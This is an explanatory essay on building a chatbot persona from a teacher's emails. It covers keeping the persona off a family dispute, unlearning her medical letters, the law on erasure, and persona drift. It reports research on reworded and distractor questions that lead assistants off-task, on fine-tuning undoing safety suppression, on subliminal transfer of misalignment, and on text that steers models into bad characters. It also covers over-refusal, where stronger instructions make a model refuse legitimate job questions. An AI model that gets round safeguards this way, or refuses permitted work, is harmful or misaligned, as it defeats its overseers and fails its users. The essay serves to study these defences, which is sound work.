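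Answering one off-topic question can also make a persona more likely to answer another. In another experiment, the researchers asked a human-resources assistant a second off-topic question just after it had answered a reworded one. Llama-3.3 refused 53.0% of plain questions at this point, compared with 99.6% at the start of a conversation. Its refusals of reworded questions fell from 68.9% to 2.8%. Mistral and Gemma still refused about 99% of plain questions, but they also refused far fewer reworded ones. Replies within one conversation are therefore not independent, so the company has to draw its 368 test replies from separate conversations.

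A stronger instruction can help, but it sometimes makes the model refuse many questions it should answer. When Lei and colleagues followed each user message with a reminder to go back to the system prompt, Llama-3.3 refused 85.4% of the reworded questions and still answered 98.3% of the questions about its job. With the same reminder, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusal rate on the reworded questions rose from 37.3% to 93.8%, but the share of job questions it answered fell from 96.7% to 56.6%.

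The teacher's case is probably harder than this benchmark. A bank's assistant has only one permitted subject and loses little by refusing whenever it is in doubt, whereas her persona should talk freely about everything except one subject. A question about her mother's house is also much closer to the questions her grandchildren are allowed to ask than an exam question is to banking.

### Training the persona to refuse

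The company can also fine-tune the model on examples in which the persona declines to answer questions about the dispute. The restriction is then encoded in the model's parameters and works even if the system prompt is missing.

*CantTalkAboutThis* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues, 2024), an early study from the chip maker NVIDIA, compared this approach with instructions alone. The researchers used a language model to write 1,080 conversations between users and assistants in nine fields, including health, insurance and taxes. For each conversation, the model also wrote five distractors, which are user messages that lead away from the assistant's task. For example, after booking a flight, the user asks how to get a pilot's licence. In the training data, the assistant answers each distractor with a stock apology, saying it can only answer questions related to the scenario. The researchers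 kept the banking conversations for testing and trained a model with 43 billion parameters on the rest.

This training raised the share of distractors the model declined in the banking conversations from 22.9% to 99.2%. The researchers then asked two specialists in dialogue systems to write 100 distractors for 20 of the conversations. The trained model declined only 74.7% of these, and the untrained model declined 10.1%. GPT-4 Turbo, which had the instruction but not the training, declined 74.0% of the original distractors and 52.5% of the specialists' distractors.

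People wrote harder distractors because they stayed closer to the conversation. In an example from Sreedhar and colleagues, a user has just booked a flight to Miami. Asking for a good book would obviously change the subject, but asking about the best beaches near Miami seems to follow naturally, even though the assistant is only there to book flights. The teacher's relatives would write better test questions than a language model, and if her company tests the persona with the model's questions, it will probably overestimate how well the restriction works.

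The researchers also trained a version on distractors written by a different language model, Mixtral. It declined 94.9% of the human-written distractors, but about 20% of its refusals were replies to legitimate messages, compared with 4% for the first version. Mixtral had often labelled legitimate questions as distractors. The researchers filtered these out, but any that remained would have taught the model to refuse too often.

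The scoring was crude because it relied on phrases such as "I am sorry". It could count an apology followed by an answer as a success, and a tactful change of subject as a failure. This may have favoured the trained models, which had learned the stock apology. The test also provides little evidence about forbidden subjects specifically, because only 17.5% of the human distractors (fewer than 20 questions) broke a rule against a named subject. Most of the others strayed from the assigned task or broke a rule about how to conduct the conversation.

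Refusal training also affected behavior other than refusals. The 43-billion-parameter model's score on RuLES, a test of following rules in games and security tasks, rose from 0.50 to 0.69. That side effect was welcome, but the teacher's company can't count on others being welcome too. If every training refusal is the same corporate apology, the persona may start to sound like a helpdesk on other subjects. Refusals written in her voice would be better, perhaps "That's between me and my family, but do tell me about the new job." The company also needs examples of the persona happily talking about Peter and the swimming lessons. If every training message that names Peter ends in a refusal, the model can fit the data perfectly by refusing whenever his name comes up.

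Even after good refusal training, the company can promise only a refusal rate. The training is also harder to undo than an instruction, so if the teacher and Peter make up, the company will have to train the persona again.

### Filters and their false alarms

A filter is separate software that checks messages before they reach the model, or replies before they reach the user. When an input filter detects a question about the dispute, it can return a fixed reply instead of passing the question to the model. But the persona may bring up the dispute unprompted, for example while describing a family Christmas, so the company also needs an output filter. An output filter has to check the whole reply before the user sees any of it, which makes users wait.

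The simplest filters look for particular words. A filter that blocked "Peter" would stop the swimming story but let through "My brother cheated me." A language model can judge the meaning instead. *Disclose with Care* (2026) describes such a check for a chatbot that conducts interviews. A second model receives the chatbot's latest message, the current interview question, and keywords for the current topic and for topics to avoid. It outputs whether the message is acceptable and how confident it is in that judgment. If the message is off topic, the software can have the chatbot rewrite it. The second model will sometimes be wrong because it is also a language model.

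Rare subjects make even small error rates costly. Suppose the persona receives 100,000 messages and 500 of them touch on the dispute. A filter detects 99% of these and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest. It catches 495 messages and misses 5. It also blocks 1% of the other 99,500, which is 995 innocent messages. Of its 1,490 blocks, only a third are right. In general,

share of blocks that are right = d × t / (d × t + f × (1 − t))

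where d is the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and t the share of messages that touch the topic. In the example, t is 0.5%. If the dispute came up in 10% of messages, the same filter would be right in 92% of its blocks. For half the blocks to be right at the lower share, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.5%. The company can usually make a filter less sensitive to achieve this, but then it will miss more of the 500.

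Those 5 misses are 1% of the questions about the dispute, ten times the rate of one in 1,000 that the company was considering promising. But the company doesn't have to rely on the filter alone. Suppose the instruction and the refusal training have already reduced mentions to 100 in every 1,000 draft replies to such questions. An output filter with the same error rates lets through 1 of those 100 drafts and 891 of the 900 harmless ones, and has the persona rewrite the rest. About one delivered reply in 900 then mentions the dispute. This assumes that the filter misses drafts at random. In practice, a veiled allusion is likely to get past both the persona's training and the filter, so the true rate would be higher.

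No filter can catch everything, because whether a sentence reveals the dispute can depend on what the reader already knows, and the filter has only the text.

### How a restriction changed Replika

In February 2023, Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika, an app that gives each user an AI companion. Luka is the company of Eugenia Kuyda, who had earlier built the bot from her friend Roman's messages. The role-play had been available to paying users. Many users were deeply attached to their companions, and many regarded them as partners or spouses.

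On 3 February the Italian data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could reach sexual content. Replika's developer, Luka, then removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. According to Motherboard, it did so by changing its filters. Companions that had previously joined in now answered sexual messages with stock lines such as "Let's do something we're both comfortable with." In The Decoder's *Replika reveals a fundamental chatbot dilemma by censoring erotic chats*, users report that the filter also sometimes reacted to relationship talk that wasn't erotic.

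Users complained about more than the missing subject. *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back*, a Reuters story by Tong (2023), describes Travis Butterworth, who considered himself married to his companion, Lily Rose. After the change, he called her "a shell of her former self". Kuyda wrote that a common thread in the stories users had sent her was that their Replika's "personality was gone".

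De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, measured the reaction in 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before 3 February to 141 a day afterwards, while positive posts rose from 24 to 60. Posts that mentioned mental-health problems went from 4 in 3,072 to 63 in 9,721, a fivefold increase in their share. The researchers also read 100 posts that their software had classified as sad. In 60 of them, the writer was sad about changes in the companion, and in the other 40, the writer felt that the companion was lost altogether. People who post on a forum during a crisis aren't typical users, so these figures can't show how many users felt this way.

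To test the cause, De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update that either made their companion cold and rejecting or changed nothing about it. Participants rated how strongly they felt that the original companion was gone, on a scale from 0 to 100. Among those who also imagined having the option to restore the old version, the average was 70 for the cold companion and 23 for the unchanged one. That option reduced mourning for the cold companion from 51 to 39. Ratings rise with almost any change, though. In a further experiment, an update that only improved the companion's grasp of language scored 46, compared with 18 for no change. And because the participants imagined general coldness, we can't infer how people would react to the loss of a single topic.

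Some users believed that the character was still there and that the company's filter was overriding it. *We Share an Unbreakable Bond* (Rocha, 2025) examines a Replika forum with 79,000 members. Some of them described their companions as "lobotomized", but others told each other not to blame a Replika for what the filter made it say, and one reassured her companion that the messages weren't its fault.

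Luka may not have changed the model itself, but the users' complaints are good evidence that the persona changed on subjects the restriction was not meant to cover. In March, the company let people who had joined before 1 February return to the earlier version. Business Insider (2023) quotes Kuyda as saying that Replika would not support erotic content in future.

The teacher's restriction is much narrower, but her filter could do similar damage. If it blocks 1% of innocent messages, most of those are likely to be affectionate talk about family, because it most resembles the dispute. Her grandchildren would find the persona cold whenever they spoke to it affectionately. The company should therefore measure the false alarm rate separately for family messages, where it may be far higher than the overall 1%.

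### A closed list of answers

With a closed list, the teacher records or approves a set of answers, and the software picks one instead of writing a reply. The software often does this by converting the user's question, and the question paired with each approved answer, into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning. It then returns the answer whose question is closest to the user's. If none is close enough, it sends a fixed reply such as "I haven't left an answer to that." Fredbot and StoryFile's interviews are similarly limited to existing material.

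Of these restrictions, only a closed list guarantees a limit on what the persona can say. Whatever anyone types, the software can only reply with a text on the list. The company can confirm this by inspecting ordinary code, without having to estimate how a model will behave. Spitale and Germani suggest that families might have a veto over an avatar's output, and a closed list lets them veto answers in advance. Three hundred answers of 80 words each come to 24,000 words, which the teacher's daughter could read in a few hours.

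The fixed reply also solves much of the problem with refusals. Because the persona gives the same reply to questions about Peter, football, chemistry and next year's election, the grandson can learn almost nothing about a quarrel from it.

But the guarantee covers only the wording of the answers, not which questions they are used to answer. Suppose the teacher has approved "Yes, and I have never regretted it" as her answer to whether she enjoyed teaching. If a grandson asks whether she sold the house behind Peter's back and the software picks that answer by mistake, the persona confesses to the sale in words she approved.

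Rocha describes a milder case from Replika, which mixed generated text with predefined phrases chosen from a database. A user was commiserating with his companion about the new restrictions when he told it that he hated its creators. This triggered a scripted reply in the company's formal voice, and he posted the exchange under the title "Propaganda from Luka". Replika was not a true closed list, because a model generated its other replies, but the case shows how badly a user can react to a scripted reply at the wrong moment.

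The company can make such mistakes less harmful by approving only answers that name their own subject, which excludes bare answers such as "Yes" and "Of course not". "I loved teaching and never regretted it" would confuse someone who had asked about the house, but nobody would mistake it for a confession. The daughter could also read each answer after the ten questions she would least like it to follow, and reword any answer whose meaning changes.

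A persona restricted to a closed list of answers approved by the teacher lacks most of what people want from a persona. It can't help a former pupil with an essay or respond to a grandchild's news, and after a few weeks of visits the family will have heard all its answers. The company might therefore combine the methods, using a filter to send every question about the family to the closed list. The generative persona would handle the rest, so pupils could still have a real conversation. But the bound then applies only to questions the filter detects. If it detects 99% of the 500 questions about the dispute, 5 would still reach a model that writes its own replies.

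If the teacher needs the persona to be *unable* to discuss the dispute, every reply has to come from the list. If she can accept some rate of failure, whether the training data included the dispute matters much more. A persona trained without it has less to reveal when a question gets through, though it may still be able to infer some of it from the rest of her emails.

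## Deleting material from the data and from the model

Suppose that 20 of the teacher's 4,000 emails are letters to her doctors about her Parkinson's disease, and that only they and her daughter know she has it. The teacher has asked the company to remove these letters, and she probably also expects that nobody will learn of the illness from the persona. People could still learn of it from the persona even after the company removes the letters.

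### Three acts called deletion

The simplest method is to remove the letters from the collection before training. The model then never processes them, so they can't affect its parameters. Finding every copy is hard, though. She may have forwarded one letter to her daughter and quoted another to a friend, and a search for emails addressed to doctors would miss both.

After training, the company has to remove the letters' influence from the parameters. This is called unlearning, and the examples to be unlearned are the forget set. The company must either train a new model without the letters or adjust the old one until it resembles a model that never saw them.

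The company could also leave the knowledge of the illness in the parameters and use refusal training or an output filter to try to keep the persona from talking about it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) calls this suppression and distinguishes it from removal. The paper points out that most methods researchers describe as unlearning for generative models are suppression and don't attempt to guarantee that the data has stopped influencing the model. A customer who hears that a company has "unlearned" her letters therefore knows very little about what the company did.

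### Matching a model that never saw the letters

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, set out a precise definition of removal for language models. Training involves chance, so retraining on everything except the forget set could produce many different models. Unlearning is exact if it produces each possible model with the same probability as retraining would.

Approximate unlearning allows a small difference. In its best-known form, the following must hold for every set S of possible models:

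Pr(unlearned model is in S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(retrained model is in S) + δ

The same inequality must hold with the two models swapped. The smaller ε and δ are, the closer the match, and if both are zero the unlearning is exact.

Let S contain every model that names the teacher's illness in more than 1% of its replies to questions about her health, and let ε be 0.1 and δ 0.001. If retraining produces such a model 5% of the time, unlearning may do so at most 1.105 × 0.05 + 0.001, or 5.6% of the time. If retraining produces such a model 60% of the time, the swapped inequality requires unlearning to do so at least (0.6 − 0.001) / 1.105, or 54% of the time. In that case, a method that reliably stopped the persona from naming the illness would fail this definition, because it would not match retraining.

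### What exact deletion costs

Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to repeat only part of the work. In sharded training, a developer divides the data into separate shards, trains one model on each, and combines the models' outputs to answer a user. To delete an item, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. The developer can reduce the work further by training on each shard in slices and saving a checkpoint (a copy of the partly trained model) after each slice. Retraining can then start from the last checkpoint before the item was used. The deletion is exact, because none of the resulting models was trained on the item.

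With ten shards, deleting one letter takes at most a tenth of the original training. But if the 20 letters are scattered at random, an average of 88% of the shards (1 − 0.9²⁰) contain at least one, and most of the saving is lost. The company could put every email about health in the same shard, but only if it guessed in advance what the teacher would want to delete. Each of the ten models would also learn from just 400 emails, and the company would have to run all ten for every reply. *Inference-time Unlearning Using Conformal Prediction*, a 2026 Google paper by Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, describes such methods as too expensive for many practical uses because they require frequent retraining and a special training process.

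Exact replay keeps a single model and records how it was trained. In *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025), the record includes the order of the examples, the random seeds and the learning rate at each step. To delete an item, the software loads the last checkpoint saved before the item first appeared in training, then repeats the rest of the training with a zero-weight blank in the item's place. For a model with 2.8 billion parameters, replay produced the same parameters, bit for bit, as a separate training run that gave the deleted examples no weight.

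Replay saves little time when the deletions are scattered. For m items at random positions, it has to repeat about m / (m + 1) of the training on average, which is half for one item and 95% for 20. In the test with 2.8 billion parameters, Abdullah X deleted a random 5% of the examples, and replay took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run. The formula holds only if training goes through the data once. With three passes, every item appears in the first, so deleting even one means repeating about five-sixths of the run on average. A developer who did not keep these records during the original training can't use replay.

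The maker of a persona rarely needs either method. The company can go back to the base model and fine-tune it again on the other 3,980 emails. This took only a few hours for Panza, the system that imitated people's emails, so it may well be practical for the company too. It requires that the company has kept the base model and the remaining emails. Afterwards, the company should delete the old persona and its checkpoints. If one of the letters had ever appeared on a public website, the base model's developer might have trained on it, and the company couldn't remove it because it can't retrain the base model.

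### What the remaining emails reveal

Suppose the company retrains perfectly, and a former pupil asks the persona why she gave up the piano. In the remaining emails, she tells a friend that her hands have become too stiff to play, apologises for her tiny handwriting on a Christmas card, and says she takes her tablets half an hour before dinner. None of these emails mentions Parkinson's. But the base model has learned from medical texts that stiffness and small handwriting are signs of the disease and that some patients take their medicine well before meals.

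Suppose 1% of people her age have Parkinson's, and these three clues are 3, 10 and 15 times as common among them as among everyone else. If the clues are independent, they multiply the odds by 450, from 1:99 to 450:99, which is a probability of 82%. The three ratios are invented, and a language model doesn't work through this calculation when it writes a reply. But it has learned from its training which facts tend to occur together, so its reply to the pupil may well be that she gave up the piano because of her Parkinson's.

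Bogen and colleagues describe the same problem in general terms. After a developer retrains a model without one person's data, the model can still infer her state of health from a few facts a user supplies, perhaps her address and age, because it has learned from people like her. They also give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because the licensed images included people's own photographs of him.

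A forget set is a list of documents, so it can remove the teacher's secret only if it includes every document that hints at it. If the company removes only the 20 letters, the clues remain. If it removes every email that bears on her health, it loses much of what she wrote about music, Christmas and family dinners, and someone still has to decide which emails qualify. Even then, the persona hasn't been taught that she was well, so it could make up an illness, which could upset her family as much as the true diagnosis.

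The deletion can itself reveal information. If the persona is already in use, a grandson may have saved its old replies, and he can put the same questions to the new version. If only the replies about her hands have changed, he can guess what the company removed. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that perfect retraining does not prevent such comparisons, and that they can expose people who never asked for a deletion. Suppose a service publishes the median of five salaries, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 thousand, and takes the lower middle value when the number is even. It first publishes 40 thousand. When the person earning 60 thousand deletes her entry, it publishes 30 thousand, which is someone else's salary.

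For a specially constructed task, Cohen and colleagues prove that an attacker who controls a small number of entries can reconstruct almost the whole dataset by deleting those entries one at a time. They did not attack a language model, so the proof does not establish how much a persona would leak this way. Still, the company has another reason to remove the letters before anyone talks to the persona, because an attacker would then have no earlier version to compare with the later one.

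### Certifying the data or certifying the answers

Researchers disagree about which of these goals should be called unlearning. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the term for matching a retrained model, and to call everything else suppression, editing or refusal. They object that many papers test their methods by asking about the forgotten material and counting a failure to answer as success. A model that always says "I don't know" does very well on such a test, even if the data still influences it in other ways. A properly retrained model can do worse, because it sometimes infers part of the answer.

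One test, TOFU, uses invented authors so that researchers can train a comparison model that has never seen data about them. According to Yoon and colleagues, several later papers used TOFU but left out the comparison, and so measured only whether the model stopped producing the information. Yoon and colleagues are also concerned that training data can influence a model beyond the facts it contains. A model trained on someone's maths solutions without permission might stop reproducing them and still be better at maths because of them. Similarly, the letters might have given the persona a resigned tone that remains after it has learned never to mention the illness.

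Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, want to replace the goal of matching a retrained model with statistical guarantees about what the deployed model says. They would rather have a model that trained on a person's data but comes with a certificate that it doesn't reveal private facts about her than one that never trained on her data but may still reveal such facts.

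Their best argument is that the retrained model can itself produce the unwanted output, as the piano question shows. They also point out that a dishonest owner could fake the evidence. Earlier research found that an owner can produce a training record that omits an item, even though training with the item would have led to the same parameters. So a customer can't rely on the record alone, although an independent auditor who watched the training could help.

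A third, weaker argument, from Alkhatib and colleagues, is that closeness to a retrained model guarantees nothing about behaviour, because a small change in parameters can cause a large change in outputs. This is a good objection to methods that only measure the distance between two sets of parameters. But the ε and δ definition covers every set of models, including a set defined by the models' outputs, which is why it could limit the chance of getting a persona that names the illness. Its guarantee is still too weak for the teacher, because the retrained model may also produce such a persona.

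Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues have built a system that offers the kind of guarantee Alkhatib and colleagues want. Like the output filter for the family dispute, it has failed drafts rewritten, here using comments from a second model, the verifier. The number of attempts is limited. The researchers set the limit by counting how many attempts each of a set of calibration prompts needs and choosing a number that covers nearly all of them. If the target failure rate is α, a new prompt drawn in the same way as the calibration prompts then gets an acceptable reply with probability at least 1 − α.

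If the verifier misjudges a share v of replies at random, this guarantee falls to (1 − α) × (1 − v). For a target of one failure in 1,000, the company would need at least 999 calibration prompts, but with a verifier that is wrong 2% of the time, the guarantee would be only 0.999 × 0.98, or 97.9%, which allows about 21 failures in 1,000. The company would have to improve the verifier before more calibration prompts or more attempts could help much.

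There are good reasons to remove the letters even if such a system works. The teacher may object to a company using them at all, whatever the persona says. Bogen and colleagues note that where the problem is a lack of consent, suppressing outputs might be irrelevant, while removing the data could be enough even if the model can still infer something about the person. Suppression can also require the company to keep a record of the secret, because the verifier can only recognise a reply about Parkinson's if it is set up to look for one.

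Removal also protects details that nobody could work out from the other emails. The persona might infer that she has Parkinson's, but it is unlikely to guess her neurologist's name, the dose she takes, or what she wrote about being afraid. An output guarantee covers these details only for questions like those in the calibration set. If the details appear only in the letters and the model never saw the letters, it can reveal them only by a lucky guess, whatever question it is asked.

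### Forgotten content that comes back

Another weakness of suppression is that later changes to a model can undo it. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments in which supposedly forgotten content reappeared after a little more fine-tuning, or after quantisation, which stores the parameters with fewer digits to save memory. A company may do either for reasons unrelated to the deleted material.

The most thorough comparison of suppressing knowledge with removing it before training concerns dangerous biology. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) aimed to produce a model that stays ignorant even when someone tries to teach it. According to its survey of earlier work, further fine-tuning could consistently undo existing safeguards within several hundred steps, and often fewer.

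O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, filtering the text first for some of them. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of biological keywords, or 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. For comparison, they applied circuit breaking to a model trained on unfiltered text. This suppression method trains small add-ons to scramble the model's internal processing of the unwanted subject.

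The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons. The original questions were easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, so they removed those that other models could answer from the options alone. Before any tampering, filtering and circuit breaking worked about equally well, and neither did much harm to the models' general knowledge.

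The difference appeared with further training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, with no attempt to restore the knowledge, quickly made circuit breaking ineffective but did not improve the filtered models' scores. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens about the forbidden subject, more than ten times as much as the suppression methods withstood. As O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, 10,000 steps is not much for a determined attacker. The models were less capable than other open models of their size and had no training as chatbots.

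The filtered models could still use information that someone gave them. They did well on a test in which each of 1,000 questions came with a scientific paper summary that contained the answer. Similarly, if the teacher's daughter mentions Parkinson's in a conversation, a persona that never saw the letters can discuss it for the rest of that conversation. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the summaries, so it complements filtering. But no combination of the two methods withstood an attack that used both further training and the summaries.

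O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that occur in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness. In other studies, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than models trained with it. If this is right, leaving out the letters should keep the persona from learning the teacher's dose but probably won't keep it from sounding resigned.

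### Traits in text that never mentions them

Subliminal learning, which Ye and colleagues used to build some of their surprising datasets, can pass a tendency from one model to another even when the training data contains only numbers. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a "teacher" language model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They kept only outputs that consisted of numbers in a strict format, then fine-tuned a "student", a second copy of the same base model, on them. The student became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

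The effect also occurred with other animals, with trees, and with computer code or worked maths problems in place of numbers. A misaligned teacher passed on its misalignment in the same way, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations. Neither the researchers nor a language model asked to classify the data could reliably detect the hidden trait. Filtering by content therefore offers little protection against this effect.

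The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student had different base models. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher influenced a GPT-4.1 nano student but not one based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did influence each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same earlier version.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this. If the student and teacher start from the same parameters, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher. In a simplified version of the proof, let Δ be the small change in parameters that turned the starting model into the teacher. For a given input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how each output responds to each parameter. If training reduces the squared difference between the outputs, the student's step is proportional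 to JᵀJΔ. Its dot product with Δ is proportional to |JΔ|², which is never negative, so the step can't lead away from the teacher. This is true whether the input is about owls or numbers. The calculation doesn't apply if the student starts from different parameters.

Later work shows that a shared base model makes the effect much stronger but isn't necessary for it. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many pairs of small models and counted how often the student came to favour the teacher's animal more than every comparison student did. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, this happened in 97% of runs, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points in those runs. When they had different starting parameters and saw their pretraining data in a different order, it happened in 19% of runs, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

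It is less clear how the numbers carry the preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises two proposals. In one, the model's probabilities for different tokens are linked, so that making "owl" more likely also makes "087" more likely, and vice versa. In the other, an instruction to love owls acts like adding a fixed direction to the teacher's activations, and the student learns a similar direction. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. That can't be the whole explanation, because Tang and colleagues also observed the effect when they trained all of a model's parameters.

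Tang and colleagues found that how often each number appears can account for much of the effect. They replaced the teacher's sequences with random ones that matched the originals only in these frequencies. In Pythia models, 40% to 92% of the effect remained, but in OLMo, another family, only 5% to 36% did, so no single explanation is likely to fit every model.

This matters to the company if it reuses the old persona's writing. Suppose it trained the first version on all 4,000 emails and had that version write 10,000 sample conversations. After the teacher's request, it deletes the letters and every conversation that mentions health, then trains a new persona on the rest. Because the new persona starts from the same base model, the conditions are ideal for subliminal learning, and it might acquire the letters' resigned tone even though it wasn't trained on them. The company should therefore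 delete all of the old persona's output, not only the conversations that mention health.

The experiments don't show that the new persona would learn the diagnosis. Most of them transferred simple preferences, as Nature Asia notes in its summary of the peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026). An occasional preference for owls is also much easier to pass on than a neurologist's name. The emails themselves don't raise this concern, because a person wrote them.

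### What the law asks

In the European Union, Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have organisations erase their personal data in some circumstances. The right applies, for example, when someone withdraws their consent and the organisation has no other legal ground for using the data. It does not apply when, for example, the organisation needs the data to comply with another law. Health data has extra protection, and a company that wants to train a persona on medical letters would normally need the patient's explicit consent.

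If the teacher withdraws her consent, the company clearly has to erase the files. It is less clear whether the company also has to change the model. Researchers often assume that the right to erasure covers trained models, but according to Bogen and colleagues this is still open to debate. The answer depends largely on whether a model contains personal data.

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model does not store personal data. It reasoned that the parameters hold only fragments of language and the relations between them, none of which identifies a particular person. On this view, people can exercise their rights over a system's inputs and outputs, but not over the model itself.

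The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a stricter view in December 2024. It said a model is anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data about the people in its training data, deliberately or through ordinary questions, is insignificant, and that authorities have to judge this case by case. It added that models designed to provide information about a particular person can't be anonymous, and gave the example of a model fine-tuned on someone's voice recordings to imitate their voice. A persona trained on a woman's emails to imitate her replies seems very close to that example.

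The law sometimes accepts suppression instead of deletion. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Google had to remove certain links from searches for a person's name, but only in its European versions. The ruling did not necessarily require Google to delete the underlying data. Some privacy laws also make allowances when deletion would take disproportionate effort, but a company that can retrain a persona within hours would find it hard to rely on them.

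California's regulators also treat inferences as personal data when a business uses them to build a profile of someone. If the persona told a user that the teacher had Parkinson's and the software saved the remark in its notes, the company might have to delete the note, even though it had never kept the letters.

The GDPR stops applying to her personal data when she dies, although member states may make their own rules for the data of dead people. France lets people leave instructions about what should happen to their data after death, and Denmark extends protection for ten years. In a country with no such rule, her heirs could not use the GDPR to have her letters erased on her behalf.

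Living people, including her brother Peter and her grandchildren, would still have rights over the personal data about them in her emails. Even her medical history might concern someone else. In 2007 the EU's advisory group of data protection authorities gave the example of a dead woman whose haemophilia, a hereditary disorder, meant that her son had it too.

If the teacher wants her wishes to hold after her death, she should put them in her contract with the company. The contract could list the 20 letters and require the company to train from the original base model without them. It should also cover checkpoints, backups and anything an earlier version of the persona wrote, and name someone who can request further deletions when she no longer can.

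## Keeping a persona stable in conversation and through updates

Once the teacher's persona is in use, the company stops training it, but its behaviour can still change. If her grandson spends an evening telling it about his divorce, its last replies may sound little like her. Researchers call this shift away from the intended persona "persona drift". It doesn't alter the model's parameters, so his next conversation starts with the original persona. The company can also change the persona for everyone by editing its instructions or moving it to a new base model.

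### Why a conversation changes the persona

The model computes each reply from all the text before it, including the persona's own earlier replies. If the persona selection model is right, every message from either side is evidence about which character is speaking. After a grandmother persona gives three curt answers, another curt answer becomes more likely.

Drift may also occur because the system prompt loses influence. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites earlier work in which models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. The suspected cause is attention decay. Attention determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next one, and a longer conversation spreads it over more text. A 500-token prompt makes up half of a 1,000-token text but only 5% of a 10,000-token one.

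These explanations predict different kinds of drift. If the prompt is losing influence, the persona should fall back towards the base model's default assistant, whatever the subject. If evidence is accumulating, the persona could turn into any character the conversation suggests. Training the persona into the parameters makes it less dependent on the prompt, but may not stop evidence in the conversation from changing it.

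### The mixture argument

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned the idea of accumulating evidence into a theorem. They treat the model as a mixture of a badly behaved component, P₋, and a well-behaved one, P₊:

P(text) = α × P₋(text) + (1 − α) × P₊(text)

The weight α is the share of the bad component before anyone has typed anything. By Bayes' rule, after a conversation s,

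odds of the bad component = α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s)

Suppose a hostile character starts with odds of 1 to 10,000, and each turn is three times as likely under that character as under the intended one. After five turns the odds are 243 to 10,000, a probability of about 2%. They first pass even after the ninth turn, when they reach 19,683 to 10,000, or 66%. A company that tested only short conversations would hardly ever see this character.

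Training that makes the character ten times rarer at the start delays the crossing only from the ninth turn to the eleventh. The number of turns depends on the logarithm of the starting odds, and the theorem has the same form. Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 to 1 and prove that some text can bring the model's average score within ε of the bad component's. The text needs at most about this many sentences:

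(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

Here β is the least amount by which an average sentence from the bad component raises the log odds. If each turn in the example counts as one sentence, β is log 3, and the formula gives about 12 turns for ε = 0.1.

A protective system prompt increases the required length roughly in proportion to its own length. Generating n replies and choosing the best-behaved one adds log n / β to it, or about four turns for the best of 100. The model's own replies can also help, because a refusal to be cruel adds evidence of kindness to the text. If each user message triples the hostile character's odds and each reply halves them, that character does not become more likely than not until the 23rd exchange.

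The mathematics is sound, but its assumptions are strong. Anyone can divide a probability distribution into two parts, but the theorem also requires the bad part to behave badly after any text and to remain distinguishable from the good part however long the text becomes. Nobody can extract such a part from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues substituted a copy of Llama 2 fine-tuned to behave badly. When they fed its sentences to the original chat model, about three were enough to change that model's behaviour. This result fits the theory but doesn't show that the model is such a mixture.

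The theorem also shows only that a suitable text exists. The proof takes that text from the bad component itself, and a grandson describing his divorce won't write anything like it. The argument is therefore another reason not to promise that a model can *never* behave in a certain way, but it doesn't show how often ordinary conversations go wrong. It doesn't apply to a closed list of answers.

### The Assistant Axis

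Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured drift inside three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, including a consultant, a jester and a ghost. For each role they used five system prompts and 240 questions, which gave 1,200 replies, and a judge model discarded those that didn't play the part. They averaged the activations over the remaining replies to get a vector for the role, and did the same for replies in which the model behaved as its usual self. Then

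Assistant Axis = average for the default assistant − average of the role vectors

Projecting a reply's activations onto this direction gives a number that is high when the model is close to its default persona. When the researchers pushed activations towards the low end, the models more readily took on other identities. For example, Qwen claimed to have been born in São Paulo when told to act as an economist.

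The researchers then had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations in each of four domains. The tested models stayed near the default when they helped with coding or writing. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in discussions of their own nature, regardless of which of three language models played the user.

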